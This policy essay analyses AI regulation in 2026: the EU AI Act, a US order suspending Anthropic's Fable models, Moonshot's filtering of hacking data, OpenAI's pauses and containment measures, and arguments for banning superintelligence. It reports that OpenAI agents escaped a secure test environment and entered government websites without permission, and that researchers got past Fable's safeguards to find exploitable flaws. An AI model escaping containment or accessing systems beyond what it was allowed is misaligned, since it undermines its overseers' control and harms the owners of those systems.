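Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance per year of disastrously losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 9.6%. If one developer eliminates its own risk and the others don't change, the chance falls to about 7.8%, a reduction of nearly a fifth. A country can therefore lower the risk of accidents by regulating the developers inside its borders, provided the work doesn't move to less careful developers.

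Countries can also protect themselves from attacks without controlling anyone's AI. A hospital that fixes security flaws in its software is safer from hackers, whatever model they use. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check whether a customer is trying to buy part of a dangerous virus. These measures reduce a country's exposure to the hazard rather than the hazard itself, so they still work if AI work moves abroad.

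### The AI Act's safety duties

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to warrant extra safety duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand changes and, as a last resort, order the model off the European market.

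Better testing for the European market could also protect people elsewhere through the Brussels effect. But the duties the EU places on developers don't cover a model kept out of Europe, and they do little about accidents during research. The Commission also can't recall a copy of an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it.

The clearest effect so far is on companies' written safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses serious risks under both the AI Act and California's 2025 law. It covers released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI already had a safety document, much of it from 2023, so some of this work probably predates the legal duty.

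No study has shown that the EU AI Act's duties made a model safer. A good study would be difficult because the same models are used in Europe and America, which leaves no unaffected models to compare. An EU rule's effect also becomes harder to measure as the rule spreads. The drawbacks seem small so far, since GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed releases.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* criticises the Act for not directly addressing human extinction, though it notes that the Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems. The criticism applies less to the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 to explain the duties for powerful models, which lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess. But assessing that risk doesn't prevent it, and developers don't have to sign the code.

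### The American order against Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against hacking. Selected organisations that protect important software could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

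Anthropic made this withdrawal because of a legal requirement, though it chose how to comply. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls it the first time government action led to the suspension of general access to a model. Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023 affected only that country.

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order removed almost none of this danger, because attackers could get the same help from other models.

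Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake in that conclusion. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. A review before Anthropic's customers lost access might have shown whether cheaper models could do the same thing.

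The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. So the order, or the negotiations that followed it, changed the product, but the gain was small if the technique gave attackers nothing new. A short deadline for the same repair might have achieved as much without the suspension.

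In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but objects that the order to suspend access didn't come from a transparent process based on technical facts. Critics in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, went further. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the order "cartoonish". Gary Marcus expected it to persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home, which would move skills as well as customers abroad. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for describing its own product as a weapon, but pointed out that US attempts to restrict encryption exports in the 1990s had mostly failed.

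The suspension also hurt cybersecurity defenders. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to Mythos models to find flaws in their own software. While these institutions were cut off, attackers could keep using other models.

Gordon expected Chinese open-weight models to benefit. Shares in the Chinese developer z.ai rose over 30% after it released GLM-5.2 that week. But demand for Chinese models was already high. They held the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, in a week that had mostly passed when the order came.

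On OpenRouter, Anthropic's traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens (word fragments) between the week of the order and the next, while GLM-5.2's rose from nothing to about 1.5 trillion. Most of GLM-5.2's new traffic therefore probably came from sources other than Anthropic, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic's traffic might have grown without the order. Some customers also switched to Anthropic's older models, which stayed available.

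### Moonshot's filtering

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that British and American government researchers ran before the model's weights became public. One test used 41 known flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

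Kimi K3 did better on a simulated company network, where it completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. But Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting attacks in these tests.

Moonshot changed its approach with K3.1 Pro, released in October, by removing hacking material from the training data while keeping general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws.

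| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model is still far better at hacking than K3, and an attacker who finds it too limited can try DeepSeek's. The filtering therefore reduced a real hazard, but probably lowered total risk only slightly. It would achieve more if every developer of open-weight models did the same.

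Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But the proposal was still a draft, and Moonshot must have chosen its training data long before it appeared. Limiting the model's hacking ability therefore looks like the company's own choice, though Moonshot may have known that rules were coming.

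Filtering has an advantage over most safeguards on open-weight models because its effects remain in every copy. Someone with hacking data and enough computing power can still undo it by training the model further, but that takes more than a laptop. Moonshot AI lists *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* at 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would need roughly a hundred times the memory of a powerful gaming graphics card. Criminal groups and governments can rent machines with that much memory, but most casual hackers would have to use the model through a hosting company, which can watch for abuse.

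A safeguard in one country may have weakened a model in another. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an American accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would have contained little about hacking, which could explain why K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. If so, the effect didn't last, as K3.1 Pro's scores show.

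### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work because of safety concerns. Anthropic didn't follow, arguing that its own safeguards already prevented the behaviour that would call for a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents had escaped a secure test environment, even though it had strengthened its security after an earlier attack on the AI site Hugging Face. The agents had also entered government websites without permission. Later that month, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

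The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI described its new precautions in November, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) summarises them. Training now takes place without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds.

No law or government order required OpenAI to pause, though it was under political pressure and its executives were about to meet President Trump. It was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan that month. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing, but this doesn't show that the safety concerns were false.

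The containment measures address the hazard directly, because an agent without an internet connection can't enter a government website. They also lower the risk of an accident at OpenAI even if every rival continues. But OpenAI's previous fixes failed, and the new ones have been in use for only weeks. They aren't cheap either. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the cost of an earlier measure, and a company that spends a fifth more on computing may fall behind one that doesn't.

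A law may get rival developers to take precautions that they wouldn't all agree to voluntarily. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a joint pause with rivals but might struggle to get their agreement. A US law requiring offline training would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike, so none of them would lose ground to the others by being careful, though they could still lose ground to Chinese developers.

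### How much time one country can gain

There are few leading AI developers, and they need large numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make. They also want customers in America and Europe. This makes them easier to regulate than people who write computer viruses. Chinese open-weight models are the main weakness of any American rule. According to Gordon, DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the best models.

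Suppose the United States stops its developers from building some dangerous ability for *T* months. Chinese developers are *g* months behind, and without American models to learn from they progress at a fraction *s* of their usual speed. The world then gets the ability later by

delay = the smaller of *T* and *g*/*s*.

If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep their pace, a two-year American halt delays the ability by six months. If they slow to half speed, the delay is a year. Some slowdown is plausible if they do train on American models' answers. Chip controls might slow them further, though US officials accuse Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips, which suggests that the controls can be evaded.

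Delaying attackers' access to the best models by six months can be valuable against cyberattacks, because defenders can use those models to repair software in the meantime. The same delay helps much less against a permanent danger, unless governments use the time to reach an agreement or researchers use it to make the technology safer.

### The request to pause cryptography research

Cryptography is a harder case because the same discovery helps attackers and defenders. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, except for work by a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

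In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They didn't announce a pause. These measures are also voluntary, since the agency issued a request rather than a legal order.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If another government finds the same flaw, an American pause leaves banks and hospitals relying on cryptography that someone else can break.

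A pause makes more sense if rivals are unlikely to find the flaw soon, because publicity would then help attackers most. But replacing encryption is slow, so learning of a flaw a year late could be harmful. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target for moving its own systems to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A rule that limits publication until engineers have a repair would keep most of the pause's protection and lose less of the research.

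### The case for a ban and the replies

The case for strong precaution rests on harm that nobody can undo. Doctors learned from thalidomide, and governments acted after scientists discovered the ozone hole, but if an AI system escaped human control and killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act therefore want to act before anyone can prove the danger.

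Some expert opinion supports taking the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century, though this doesn't mean they considered it likely. The article argues that a small chance of extinction is enough to require action, and that states already have a duty to act under the human right to life.

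Part of that legal argument relies on the precautionary principle being a general principle of international law, a question the WTO panel on GM crops declined to settle in 2006. Even if the duty exists, a government would still have to work out which measure would be effective.

Opponents answer that a ban would sacrifice enormous benefits. A more capable AI might find treatments years earlier, and people who die in those years can't be compensated later. Supporters reply that extinction would be worse than delay, because a delayed cure still helps everyone who comes afterwards. They can also point out that a ban on future systems needn't remove the AI that doctors and programmers use now.

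That reply works only if the law defines the forbidden systems narrowly. Reason objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would cover AI already in use, which is a strong objection to this bill but not to every ban. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Even that ban could be hard to define, because AI already writes much of the code at leading developers.

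The most serious objection to a halt by one country is that rivals would continue. Supporters can reply that the United States has most of the leading developers, and that a treaty requires someone to stop first. The Montreal Protocol succeeded by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. But refrigerant factories are easier to find than a training run in a rented data centre, and China could gain far more from superintelligent AI than from the chemicals the protocol restricted. A temporary American halt tied to negotiations is easier to defend than a permanent ban by one country because it can end if other countries refuse to join.

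### How far crops are a fair comparison

Europe's experience with GM crops is a better guide to how approval systems behave than to how dangerous AI is.

| | GM crops | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | None found from eating them; some harm to wildlife from weed control | Fake images and agents that broke into other systems; no catastrophe |
| Speed of change | Years to develop a variety, then one harvest a season | Kimi's hacking score rose from 33% to 81% in about three months |
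| Copying | Someone has to grow and ship the seed | Nearly free, though large models are expensive to run |
| Undoing a release | Farmers can change seed next season, but stray genes may remain | Quick for a model on the developer's computers, impossible for downloaded weights |
| Worst case | Serious ecological damage; Taleb fears worse | Extinction, though experts disagree about the chance |

Caution about AI is easier to justify than caution about GM food because there is evidence of harm. Regulators had to imagine how a GM tomato might hurt someone, but OpenAI has disclosed what its agents did. This evidence concerns particular hazards, not AI as a whole, and there is about as little evidence against an AI that sorts holiday photos as there is against a GM tomato.

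AI changes quickly, so delay does more harm and rules are harder to write. Pioneer waited nearly sixteen years for a decision on its maize, which was still much the same plant at the end. Europe's crop regulators could therefore spend years gathering evidence about it. An AI regulator can't do that, because a model would be obsolete long before then, and so would a list of the abilities that made it dangerous.

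European ports could turn away a ship carrying unapproved maize, but customs officers cannot inspect every download of an AI model. The EU's power over crops came partly from the bulk of the goods, so border controls would probably work less well against open-weight models, which are easy to copy, than they did against crops.

AI systems differ more from one another than AI does from crops in how easily a mistake can be undone. Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours of the government's order, faster than any farmer could clear a field, but nobody can withdraw K3.1 Pro because its weights are public. A regulator can therefore let people use a hosted model and watch what happens, much as Utah is doing with prescriptions. With an open-weight model, the regulator has to find any serious danger before the developer publishes the weights.
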